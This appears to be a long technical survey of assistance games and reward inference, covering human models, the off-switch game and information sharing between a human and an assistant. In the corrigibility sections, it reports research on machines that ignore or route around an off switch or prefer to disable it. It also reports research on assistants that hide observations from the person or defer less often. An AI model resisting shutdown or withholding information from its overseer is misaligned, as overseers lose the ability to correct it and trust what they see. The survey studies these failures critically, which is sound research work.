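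The asymmetry arises because a teacher plans her behaviour for a literal machine, which benefits even if it doesn't model her as teaching. A pragmatic machine treats a literal human's behaviour as a lesson when she never planned one. Milli and Dragan illustrate this with a person who walks on the pavement next to some grass. If walking on the grass is fine, a literal human uses either route equally often, while a teacher always crosses the grass to show that it is fine. Both keep to the pavement if the grass is off limits. A machine that starts at 50/50 and sees her on the pavement concludes that the grass is off limits with probability ⅔ if it is literal, and with certainty if it is pragmatic. The literal machine's belief is too weak if she is a teacher, and the pragmatic machine's is too strong if she is literal.

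The theorem implies that the literal machine has the better worst case, since the lowest payoff it can get from these two humans is U(H₀, R₀). It doesn't imply that designers should always build literal machines, because it compares two mismatched pairs that contain different humans, and a designer can only choose the machine. Which machine does better on average depends on how many people teach. If the share of teachers in the block game is q, the literal machine's average payoff is 1.6 and the pragmatic machine's is 1.2 + 0.8q, so the pragmatic machine is better if more than half of the people teach. If only 10% of people want the wide shape, the threshold rises to 78%. If more than a third of them want it, the choice of machine makes no difference, because the literal machine also puts the last block at the side every time.

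### What happened with people who tried to teach

Milli and Dragan then tested both kinds of machine on the coloured-tile demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected. Each machine started with equal probabilities on the eight possible reward functions and, after watching a person, guessed the most likely one. The pragmatic machine used a model of teaching whose parameters earlier researchers had fitted to these same demonstrations.

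As expected, the pragmatic machine did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal machine did with people who were teaching. But the literal machine also did slightly better than the pragmatic one when people were teaching. That difference wasn't statistically significant, so the safest reading is that the pragmatic machine gained nothing in the one situation it was meant for. It did beat the literal machine with simulated teachers, which means the problem was that real teachers differed from the model.

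One difference is that some people in the teaching group didn't teach much. The literal model fitted better than the teaching model for 89.7% of the people doing the task, but the teaching model fitted better for only 70% of those who were supposed to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with 70% teachers and 30% literal humans, the pragmatic machine's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal machine's hardly changed. They also tried a model in which each person acts as a teacher at some steps and literally at others. A half-and-half mixture fitted the group best, but individuals varied widely. The pragmatic machine was right 97% of the time when every simulated person followed that average mixture and 90% of the time when each had her own.

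Milli and Dragan admit that this explains only part of the result, because a pragmatic machine with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. People must have departed from the model in other ways that nobody has identified. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021), which included a study with human teachers, likewise concludes that a model of the teacher helps only when it matches how the teacher selects examples.

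One fix is for the machine to estimate how much each person teaches. In the block game with equal numbers of teachers and literal humans, a machine that could tell them apart would average 1.8 instead of 1.6. But the machine can't infer both what a person wants and how she signals it from a single block, so it would have to learn how she signals from earlier games. When Milli and Dragan gave their machine the better-fitting mixture model, it did no better on the human data.

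They explain how this can happen with an abstract example that also works with drinks. Over nine mornings, a coffee lover makes coffee twice and cocoa once, and a tea lover makes cocoa twice and tea four times. An accurate model expects the tea lover to make cocoa a third of the time, and an inaccurate one expects two thirds. The accurate model makes the nine observed drinks four times as likely. But when the machine sees cocoa, the accurate model leaves it at 50/50, while the inaccurate one makes it ⅔ sure that it is dealing with the tea lover, which is right on two of the three cocoa mornings. The probability that the machine assigns to the right person on all nine mornings is 0.125 with the accurate model and 0.148 with the inaccurate one. (The paper prints the second figure with an extra factor of ⅔, which would reverse the comparison.)

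But the example also relies on a bad prior. The machine starts at 50/50 even though the tea lover accounts for six of the nine mornings, and the bad model happens to compensate. With the right prior, the accurate model would also reach 0.148. Improving one of a machine's assumptions about a person can therefore make its conclusions worse if another assumption is still wrong.

Milli and Dragan suggest focusing on machines that are easier for people to teach, which may mean simpler machines. Participants in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* had this kind of help, since they could see the learner's current estimate of the rewards throughout.

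### More control, for those who use it

Lazarski and Fisac answer that a pragmatic machine responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control over the outcome, regardless of how accurate its model of them is. This is true in the block game, where only the pragmatic machine lets people get either shape. Even among literal humans, those who want the wide shape get 2 points with the pragmatic machine instead of 0, and the worst-served group averages 1 point instead of 0.

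But a literal human who wants the L doesn't know that her block will decide the shape, so she gives the wrong signal half the time. Her group makes up 80% of the population, and its loss lowers the average from 1.6 to 1.2. The reply is more convincing if people play repeatedly. Someone who has just seen the wrong shape built may work out that she should have used the top, whereas with the literal machine a person who wants the wide shape has nothing to discover. Lazarski and Fisac didn't test whether people learn this.

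### Too much faith in her choices

Both kinds of machine need a value for β, and a wrong one makes them too confident or too hesitant. Suppose a person with β = 1 makes coffee, so the correct belief in "coffee lover" is 0.73. A machine that assumes β = 3 arrives at 0.95 and serves coffee without asking. This earns 0.73 on average, whereas asking would have earned 0.9. If her β is 3 and the machine assumes 1, it asks a needless question and earns 0.9 instead of 0.95. Overrating her reliability loses more here, but underrating it would lose more if asking reduced the payoff by more than 0.16 instead of 0.1.

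In this example, β affects only how fast the machine learns, and enough mornings would still lead it to the right answer. Systematic mistakes by the human are harder to deal with. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe a short-sighted person on a grid who heads for a nearby reward because she looks only a few steps ahead and doesn't see a better one further away. A machine that assumes a Boltzmann-rational human with β = 10 infers that she values the near reward almost as much as the far one, and seeing her take the same route again would make it more confident in this error.

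Chan and colleagues simulated people with various biases and compared a machine that was given the type of bias with one that always assumed β = 10. Using the wrong model did far more harm than the differences between the biases. Some biases even made the reward easier to infer, as long as the machine's model included them. The short-sighted person's choices, for example, give perfect information about the rewards she can see.

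The choice of human model matters in larger games too. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a Minecraft assistant with each of their eight human models and tested every assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with the two reward-maximising models did worst, and those trained with piKL, which combines imitation of people with planning, did best. These tests also used simulated humans, so they show how the models compare with each other more than how they compare with real builders.

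### Options she never had

A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping catches her eye. She doesn't notice a cheaper, larger packet on the shelf. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. The example comes from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021), which studies what happens when the machine uses the wrong list of options in the Boltzmann formula.

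If she picks something that isn't on the machine's list, the machine at least knows that the list is wrong and can fall back on some safe behaviour. Freedman and colleagues therefore looked at cases in which her choice is on both lists. They simulated a person who demonstrates the best path she can think of across a grid with lava, and measured regret as the reward lost compared with a machine that knows her real options:

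| Does she have the best option? | The machine's list | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of her options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Has all of hers and some extra | −0.04 |
| Yes | Leaves out some and adds others | −0.001 |
| No, only the machine's list has it | Has all of hers and some extra | 0.23 |
| No, only the machine's list has it | Leaves out some and adds others | 2.06 |

The median regret was 0 in every row because the machine's belief usually didn't shift enough to change what it did. The first two rows cancel exactly. Freedman and colleagues prove that if the human would pick the same thing from either list, swapping her list with the machine's reverses the sign of the regret, so the errors average out to zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

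The last row is much worse, with a maximum regret of 24.7. It includes cases in which her choice is the worst option on the machine's list. Suppose a woman likes strong coffee but can find only decaf and herbal tea, and makes the decaf. If the machine assumes she was choosing between decaf, ordinary coffee and espresso, it will infer that she wants her coffee as weak as possible. If the tea had also been on its list, the machine could at least have learned that she prefers coffee to tea.

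Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err on the side of a long list. That lowers the risk of the worst case, but the peanut robot's list was too long. Most of the lists in the experiment were also random, whereas real people overlook things for reasons. In a separate test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, although a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal would have been better. This restriction alone led to a regret of 0.67.

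A wrong list can do even more damage when the machine expects to be taught, because it interprets each signal by comparing it with the alternatives. Suppose the people in the block game don't realise they can put a block on top. They all use the side, and the pragmatic machine builds the wide shape for everyone. The average falls to 0.4, compared with 1.6 for the literal machine.

### How accurate the model has to be

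No model of people will ever be perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one about a machine that picks the θ under which a set of demonstrations is most likely.

The discouraging theorem applies when actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, there is a possible human who differs from the model by as little as you like but whose true θ is very far from the machine's estimate. The demonstrated actions are the most likely ones for her. Hong and colleagues construct her by changing the model's probabilities only at the exact actions in the data. She might strongly favor pressing the pedal to exactly 0.4137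 but almost never press it to 0.4136, which is hard to imagine in a real person.

The encouraging theorem rules her out by requiring behaviour to change smoothly with θ. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more valuable to her must never make her choose vanilla. For an estimate θ̃ and true value θ*, the expected error then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[ D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi) \big]$$

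The right-hand side measures how much her real behaviour π* differs from the model π̃, averaged over the states she visits. The constant c is larger if behaviour responds more sharply to θ. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task in which the smoothness condition fails, so designers can't assume it holds.

They also bound the difference in behaviour for two biases, short-sightedness and false beliefs about how the world works. These bounds are very loose, so the practical case depends on the experiments. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and a person whose discount factor is 0.8 when the machine assumes 0.9, the bound on the divergence is 50. A divergence that large would mean that the model gives almost no probability to her ordinary behaviour.

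In grid worlds and a game about landing a spacecraft, small differences in simulated behaviour led to small errors in the estimated reward. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then gradually changed the machine's model of the player from a near-perfect pilot towards this imitation. As they did so, the reward estimate became steadily more accurate.

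Hong and colleagues conclude that a better human model will give a better estimate of the reward if their assumptions hold. They warn that if the smoothness condition fails, the estimate could be catastrophically wrong without anyone knowing. Even when the condition holds, a better model only lowers the theorem's upper bound on the error, so a particular improvement can still make the estimate worse, as in the cocoa example. The demonstrators in these tests were trying to land or reach a goal, not to teach, so the results leave open how sensitive a pragmatic machine is to errors in its human model.

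### When to stop deferring

All of this assumes that the person's true θ is among the possibilities the machine considers. If it isn't, the machine can become confident in something false, and people may want to switch it off.

An uncertain machine has a reason to let people correct it. Suppose that it can carry the full coffee pot across the rug, stop, or wait for her to decide. As before, crossing is worth 1 if she doesn't care about the rug and −2 if she does, and stopping is worth 0. Let p be the machine's belief that she doesn't care. If she always decides correctly, waiting has an expected value of p and crossing has an expected value of p − 2(1 − p), so waiting is better by 2(1 − p), which is positive if the machine has any doubt. This is the central idea of *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), in which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a machine has an incentive to accept correction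 because it knows its estimate may be wrong. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends the result to games with more players and actions, again assuming that the human is completely rational.

People make mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, waiting has an expected value of 0.9p − 0.2(1 − p), and the machine does better by crossing without waiting once p exceeds about 0.95. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), deference depends on how confident the machine is in its own decision and in hers.

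The more the machine learns about the person, the more confident it becomes in its own decision. Critics call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. A machine defers because the person can tell it something, so once it has learned all it can from her, it has no reason to wait. Even if it is still uncertain, it won't defer on questions she can't resolve, and will choose the action that does best on average across the remaining possibilities. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that the machine may not need her even at the start. If it can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, find out, and then decide.

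Whether this is a flaw depends on whether the machine is right. If p really is 0.99, a person who errs one time in ten will spoil more trips across the rug than she saves. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate about whether the behaviour is a feature or a bug. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) argues that it is a bug, using the case of a machine with a programming error.

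In Carey's main example, the machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is thus worth 2 or −50. In one machine out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty machine calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever it learns about θ. In the 5% of cases where the machine is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50, which subtracts 2.5 from the average. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, so she would be better off without the machine, whatever she does.

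Carey then tries several ways to add an off switch:

- If the machine decides for itself whether to obey the switch, the faulty one ignores it, because it expects a large reward for carrying on.
- If a hard-wired switch overrides the machine, the person can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys. This earns 0.9 on average. But if there is a route around the place where the switch works, the faulty machine takes it.
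- If the machine gets a large reward for shutting down, the healthy one shuts down as well and nobody gets any help.
- If shutting down pays exactly what the machine expected to earn by carrying on, the switch works as long as the detour costs the machine a little. It fails if the detour pays a little.

The earlier theorems don't cover these cases, because they assume that the machine's belief about θ is correct given what it has seen. Carey argues that a switch is most needed when this assumption has failed.

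One reply is to give the machine a broader set of possible rewards, including the one with the minus sign. Carey objects that the machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is far too much to compute, and that the necessary shortcuts can contain errors too. Another reply is to have the machine check whether any of its hypotheses explains her behaviour. Lazarski and Fisac expect a robot to lose confidence and do nothing when it sees an action that is unlikely under every goal. That could work against the sign error. Carey's machine assumes that people give wrong orders less than 1% of the time, so if she orders the safe action and then a shutdown, the two orders together have a probability below 1 in 10,000 under both values of θ, but the machine doesn't conclude that its model is wrong.

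But some errors leave no evidence of this kind. Carey describes a machine that obeys a human for a trial period and then acts independently if it has predicted her orders well. Suppose the machine can't tell two actions apart, one good and one bad. Each time she orders the good one, it observes only an order for "the action". It predicts these orders perfectly, passes the test and then performs the bad action forever.

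Carey would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify rigorously, that overrides everything else and that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove. He thinks such a system could fit into an assistance game but doesn't construct one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach, using a small set of separate reward functions that it claims guarantee corrigibility in a version of the off-switch game. Its definitions include an explicit test of whether the switch still works. This approach gives up the original hope that uncertainty about preferences alone would make a machine respect the off switch.

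### Helping without working out the goal

An assistant can avoid inferring the wrong reward by not inferring one at all. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues (2024) train an assistant to increase a person's influence over what happens next, which they call her *empowerment*. They measure it by the mutual information between her current action and later states, or how much knowing the action improves predictions of those states. For example, if an obstacle keeps her in the same place whichever way she pushes, the assistant can increase her empowerment by moving it, so that her actions affect where she ends up.

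Myers and colleagues prove that under certain conditions more influence guarantees more reward. If 𝓔 is her total influence over time and J the average reward she earns, then for a sufficiently patient person

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

The proof assumes that the human is Boltzmann-rational, that every state can be reached, and that all possible rewards are equally likely. So although the assistant doesn't need a model of her preferences, the guarantee still depends on one.

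They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated partner that imitated human players:

| Kitchen | Influence-maximising assistant | Assistant that inferred a reward | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

The new assistant did best in all three kitchens. But the assistant that inferred a reward was a weak baseline, since it did no better than random moves in two kitchens and much worse than random in the third. Myers and colleagues didn't compare their assistant with a solution to an assistance game, and they list the lack of real human partners among their limitations.

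In the block game, a human can gain influence but get less reward when some goals are more common than others. With the literal machine, a literal human has no influence over the finished shape, because it is always the L. With the pragmatic machine, her block decides the shape, which gives her 0.97 bits of influence, but the average reward falls from 1.6 to 1.2. Influence measures how much her choice affects the shape, regardless of whether she likes it, so a machine that always put the last block on top would also give her 0.97 bits, with an average reward of only 0.8.

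People also give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant built to keep people's options open must not obstruct such choices. Their example is a couple who decide to have a child and can no longer travel wherever they like.

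## When the human is uncertain too

In the basic assistance game, the human knows θ before the first move, and both players see the same world. Real people are often less well informed. A person may still be finding out what she likes, or she may know what she likes but lack facts about the situation. She may also have no settled preference for the machine to learn. The machine can still learn something from her choices in each case, but the choices mean different things.

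### Finding out what she likes

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who learns her tastes by trying things. A multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, is a standard model of learning by trial and error. The player has several options, and each gives a random reward with its own fixed average. She doesn't know the averages, so she must balance trying new options against using the best one so far.

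In the assistive version, the human starts each round by asking for an option, based on what she has experienced so far. The machine sees the request and decides which option she gets. She then experiences the reward, which the machine never sees.

The machine can help even though it knows less than she does, because people can be bad at learning. Suppose she knows from long experience that coffee pleases her on half of all mornings. A new tea would please her on 80% of mornings, but the first pot happens to be bad. If she always asks for the drink with the better record, she goes back to coffee for good and misses out on an average of 0.3 good cups per morning. The machine can help by occasionally serving the tea again, even though she asked for coffee, and watching whether her requests change.

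Chan and colleagues prove that this kind of help works if she asks for the option with the best record more often than for any other. The machine schedules test servings of every option, which become rarer but never stop. In the other rounds, it serves whatever she has asked for most. The average regret per round then shrinks towards zero.

### Why a learner is not a noisy expert

A machine that uses the standard Boltzmann rule assumes that the person already knows what she likes but sometimes makes mistakes. If so, the machine can serve what she asks for most often, and the total expected loss stays below a fixed limit however many rounds they play. There is no such guarantee when she still has to learn the average reward of each option, because in some cases her expected loss keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

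The same rule can trap a learner. Suppose she usually asks for the drink with the better record but picks at random one morning in ten. On her own, she would get another cup of tea about every 20 mornings. Two good cups would bring the tea's record to two out of three, and she would switch. But a machine that models her as a noisy expert treats each request for tea as a slip and serves coffee. She gets no new evidence about the tea, so she keeps asking for coffee, which the machine counts as more evidence that coffee is her favourite. Chan and colleagues prove that if the learner never experiments, in some cases the pair keeps losing reward forever.

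They tested this in simulated games of 50 rounds with four options. Each option paid 1 or 0, with a probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so someone who knew the best option from the start would earn 40 points on average. For each way of learning, they trained a neural network to assist a person who learned that way. They also trained one to assist a noisy expert, and averaged the results over 100,000 games. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no assistant:

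| How the simulated person learns | Assistant trained for her | Assistant trained for a noisy expert |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option that paid off and otherwise switches at random | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as she thinks it is the best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out very good, with some noise (upper credible limit) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
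| Plans her experiments almost perfectly (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Four of the five learners did worse with the assistant trained for a noisy expert than with no help. The near-perfect planner did slightly worse than on her own even with an assistant trained for her, because she had almost nothing to gain and the training was only approximate.

The exception, the upper credible limit strategy, is the one that Chan and colleagues describe as a model of how people behave in bandit tasks, and there the wrong assistant still helped. No people took part, so the experiment shows that the noisy-expert assumption can be harmful but not how often it would harm real users. Training an assistant for someone who is learning isn't always enough either. The assistant trained for the near-perfect planner reduced the reward of three of the other four learners. The one trained for the learner in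 the first row helped everyone except the planner.

### A poor learner who is easy to help

The person who repeats a choice after a good result and switches after a disappointing one gained the most in the table. On her own, she never settles on one choice. In the coffee and tea example above, she would still drink coffee on 29% of mornings after many years, because she goes back to it after every bad pot of tea.

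But the machine can use her requests to reconstruct every reward it didn't see, because she asks for the same drink again if her last cup was good and for another if it wasn't. It can then choose drinks as well as the best possible learner could. In the simulation, this pair had a regret of 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted learner.

This person teaches by reporting an experience and leaves the machine to work out what she prefers, unlike the coffee lover in the earlier examples, who signalled a preference she already had. Chan and colleagues also prove that the requests must carry a minimum amount of information about the best option before any machine can reliably choose it. Across the strategies they tried, people whose early requests revealed more about that option had lower regret (a correlation of −0.82).

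She gives up little by reporting here, because she doesn't have to drink what she asks for. The researchers also tried versions in which she got the drink she chose. The strategy was less attractive there, because using a choice as a signal also meant drinking it. In one of these versions, the machine either chose for her or let her choose. The trained assistant first served a range of options so that she could form an opinion, then watched her choose, and finally served what seemed to be her favourite. An assistant trained for a noisy expert skipped the first stage, because its training assumed that she had nothing to learn.

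### When to let her decide

A person may know exactly what she likes but not whether a particular action will give it to her. In *The Off-Switch Game*, the machine's incentive to defer to her depends on how well she can judge the action. Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and stopping is worth 0. On average, acting without consulting her is worth 0.2, and waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 if she knows which case it is.

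Now let her make the wrong decision with probability ε, whether from carelessness or because she lacks a fact. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6(1 - \varepsilon) - 0.4\,\varepsilon = 0.6 - \varepsilon$$

This is more than 0.2 only if ε is below 0.4. At ε = 0.45 she is right in 55% of cases, but the machine does better without her, because acting every time is right in 60%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a machine whose belief about the action's value U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, then waiting beats the machine's best alternative by

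$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here π′ measures how strongly her decision responds to the action's value, and C is the event that she overrules what the machine would have done. The first term is the machine's gain from her decisions depending on U. The second is its expected loss if she overruled it just as often but at random. If her decisions didn't depend on U, π′ would be zero and waiting could never be better. Their example of when the machine shouldn't defer is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly certain what it should do, and the toddler pressing a big red button would be little evidence of whether the car was doing it.

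A designer could try to make the machine defer more by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. That increases Δ but makes the machine less useful, since it ignores things it could have known. In the paper's calculations, this loss was steeper when the machine had more actions to choose from.

### When each of them knows something

So far, only her knowledge has varied. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let the machine have private information too. In their example, a woman wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, but the assistant doesn't. The assistant has some code for the job and knows whether it is of a legacy or a modern type, but she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

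| Her system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human should allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant always decides alone, it can average at most 0.5. In the best joint strategy, which is worth 1.75, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only if the code is modern.

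This works because she can infer from the assistant's request for permission that the code is modern. She knows whether modern code suits her system, so her answer gives the assistant the fact it lacks. Unlike in the earlier models, information also passes from the machine to the human, through the machine's decision to defer. They would earn 2 if they could tell each other what they knew, and this single implicit message gets them most of the way to that payoff.

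Garber and colleagues prove that the extreme cases are simple. If the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, there is an optimal joint strategy in which the assistant always defers to her. If the assistant knows everything relevant that the human knows, there is an optimal joint strategy in which it never defers. Both results hold even if neither of them knows the whole truth.

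Between the extremes, changing what each player knows can have counterintuitive effects on how often the assistant defers. Giving either player more information never lowers the payoff of the best joint strategy, but it can make the assistant defer less. In a variant of the example, the human knows only whether her version number begins with 1 or 2, and the assistant always waits. If she learns the full number, the best average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant waits only half the time. It runs one type of code without asking, so when it does ask, she can infer that the code is the other type. Taking information away from the assistant can also make it defer less, and so can letting it send her a limited number of messages. In one construction, allowing a single extra message changes the assistant from always waiting to almost never waiting.

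The joint strategy earns her more in all these cases, so less deference isn't obviously bad. Garber and colleagues answer that the payoff in the model may leave out part of what she wants, in which case she would have fewer chances to stop the machine. They assume a single round, a rational human and feedback that doesn't reduce the payoff, and they leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

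They also consider a person who infers nothing from the assistant's request for permission and decides only on what she already knew. Many of the same surprises occur, along with a new one, that giving her more information can reduce the pair's reward. So an assistant acting in her interest may have a reason to keep her less informed.

### Hiding things for her benefit

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) examine that temptation in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, which extends the assistance game so that each player sees only part of the world. An action *interferes* with the human's observations if another action would have had the same effects on the world and the same reward but would have shown her more. Here, "more" means that she could have produced the poorer signal herself by adding noise to the richer one.

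An assistant that shares her goals completely can still have three reasons to interfere. One is that it has no other way to tell her something it knows. Suppose the kitchen display shows the weather, and the assistant, which can't speak, has found out that the milk is sour. If they have agreed that a blank screen means sour milk, blanking it hides the forecast but keeps her from putting the milk in her coffee. Emmons and colleagues prove that such actions are sometimes necessary even if she plays optimally. They also prove that there is always an optimal joint strategy that doesn't interfere, if interference is judged by the assistant's whole strategy, including what a blank screen tells her.

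The assistant may also hide information from her to find out what she likes. Suppose there is a fresh pot and a stale pot on the table, one of coffee and one of tea, and freshness is worth 2 to her and her favourite drink 1. If she can see which pot is fresh, she takes it, whichever drink it is, and the assistant learns nothing about her taste. If the assistant covers the freshness labels, she takes her favourite drink. Her average reward that morning falls from 2.5 to 2, but if the assistant makes her a fresh drink every day from then on, knowing her favourite gains her an average of 0.5 a day over guessing, so after two days the gain exceeds the loss.

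This reason depends on her choosing only for the immediate reward. If she were teaching, she would take her favourite drink even if it were stale, and if she could talk, she would say "coffee". Emmons and colleagues prove that, in general, the incentive disappears if she plays optimally or can communicate her preferences.

The remaining reason is that she makes more mistakes when she has more information. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, if she expects coffee to be better by 3 points, she picks it 95% of the time. If the assistant tells her each morning whether it is better by 1.5 or 4.5 points, both equally likely, coffee is still always the right choice, but her average error rate doubles from about 5% to 10%. Her average score falls only slightly, from 2.86 to 2.84 points, because most of the extra mistakes happen on mornings when coffee is better by only 1.5 points. It is doubtful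 that an assistant should hide facts for such a small gain, particularly since the Boltzmann rule only roughly describes how people err.

Emmons and colleagues avoid calling any of this deception. If she knows the assistant's strategy, she can still assign correct probabilities to the state of the world, although she will be less certain. This protects her only to the extent that she knows the strategy, and a user who mistakes a blank screen for a broken one doesn't know it. In their experiments, interference let the assistant pass on private information but also destroyed useful information. The more private information the assistant had, the greater its incentive to interfere.

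Private information on both sides also rules out the earlier reduction to a single coordinator, so finding an optimal pair is NEXP-hard in general.

An assistant can try to learn what a person has misunderstood. De Peuter and Kaski's advisory system infers a person's biases, which can include a wrong or incomplete understanding of the problem. But they cite earlier work showing that an observer can't always separate biases from preferences. If a woman keeps refusing the tea, she may dislike it or wrongly believe that it contains sugar.

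### Options she can't compare

More facts don't always resolve a person's uncertainty about what she prefers. A woman may know exactly how coffee and tea will affect her and still be unable to say which is better, because coffee keeps her alert and tea lets her sleep. In decision theory, her preferences are *incomplete* if there are pairs of options that she can't rank and doesn't regard as equally good.

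Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, examine what happens when a machine makes the human choose anyway. They recast assistance as a *signalling game*, in which a sender with private information sends a message to a receiver, who then acts. The human is the sender, and her message is a set of stated preferences. The machine uses them to estimate the value she puts on each option. It can then replace her current plan with a new one, leave her plan unchanged, or propose the new plan and let her decide.

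When preferences are complete, Benavoli and colleagues recover the main results of the off-switch game. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons, a machine that kept only its single best estimate of the human's values never found it best to defer. They also argue that she always does best to state her preferences honestly, since the machine's objective is to serve them. This clearly holds if she never makes mistakes and the two plans are fixed, because the machine can hand the decision back to her. It is less clear if her message also affects which new plan the machine proposes. The human in the paperclip example gained by departing from a literal demonstration, even though the machine's only objective was to help her. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge a further exception for a person who knows in advance which mistake she will make, and they leave the proof for repeated games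 to future work.

Suppose coffee is ahead of tea by 3 points for alertness and behind by 2 for sleep. When she chooses, she gives alertness a weight of w and sleep a weight of 1 − w, so she picks coffee if 3w > 2(1 − w), or w > 0.4. If w varies from day to day around ½ with a standard deviation of 0.1, she picks coffee 84% of the time.

In general, let x be ahead of y by d₁ on one goal and d₂ on the other, and let her weight on the first goal vary around t with a small standard deviation τ. Then

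$$P(x \text{ over } y) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{t\,d_1 + (1 - t)\,d_2}{\tau\,|d_1 - d_2|}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The numerator is the average advantage of x. The denominator acts like noise, and it is large when the goals pull in opposite directions. If coffee were ahead by half a point on both goals, its average advantage would be the same as before, but she would choose it every time.

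A machine that assumes a single reward function will interpret the mornings she chooses tea as mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a machine will treat a perfectly rational person as error-prone. If it is also certain of her average preference, it will never defer to her. They see the same fault in the preference data used to train language models, because raters usually have to pick one of two answers, and they conclude that the current procedure is "flawed from the start". That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the theorem shows that forced choices can look like noise, but the paper doesn't measure how much of the noise in real ratings comes from them.

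Their remedy is to let her say that she can't choose. From that answer, the machine can infer that each option is better in some respect. In a small demonstration, their method recovered the shape of two hidden value functions from 100 such choices. A "tie" button would not be enough, because equal options are different from incomparable ones. If coffee and tea were exactly equal, she would choose the coffee once it was slightly better, but if they are incomparable, she may still be unable to choose, because the better coffee would still leave her with worse sleep.

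With several value functions, deferring to a rational human is never *dominated*, meaning no other action is better on every count. This restores the earlier result in a weaker form. When the options are incomparable, acting alone may not be dominated either, so under the theory the machine may defer but doesn't have to. Benavoli and colleagues also assume that the human keeps her current plan unless the new one is better, which favours whatever she is already doing.

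### Critics of the reward function, and replies

A model with two value functions still assumes that both are fixed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), raises a more basic objection. Benavoli and colleagues summarise it as a challenge to the utilitarian assumption that AI should maximise human preferences. They don't fully endorse utilitarianism themselves, and they leave the philosophical question aside. The objection concerns what a machine should do with human preferences, so a better method of learning them can't answer it.

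They do have replies to narrower criticisms:

- Some critics say that a machine should work with ranges of probabilities because it seldom has enough information for exact ones. The reply is that vagueness in her preferences is a separate matter from how the machine learns, and that ordinary Bayesian learning can learn incomplete preferences.
- Others say that people violate the axioms of expected utility. The reply is to learn the value of whole courses of action from her choices, without assuming that this value splits neatly into her beliefs and her tastes.
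- Exact Bayesian updating takes too much computation. The reply is that a rough estimate of uncertainty is better than none, which their simulations support.

They concede more to Garber and colleagues. If the human and the machine hold different beliefs about the world, the two may disagree about what to do even though they want the same thing, and the guarantees no longer hold. They also consider it an open problem how a machine should keep updating its beliefs over time, when even its description of the world may have to change.

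### Tastes that form along the way

An assistance game could handle changing tastes by including the human's current habits in the state of the world. The reward can then depend on those habits, while θ stays fixed and describes how she wants them to count. The mathematics allows this, but someone still has to decide how the habits should count.

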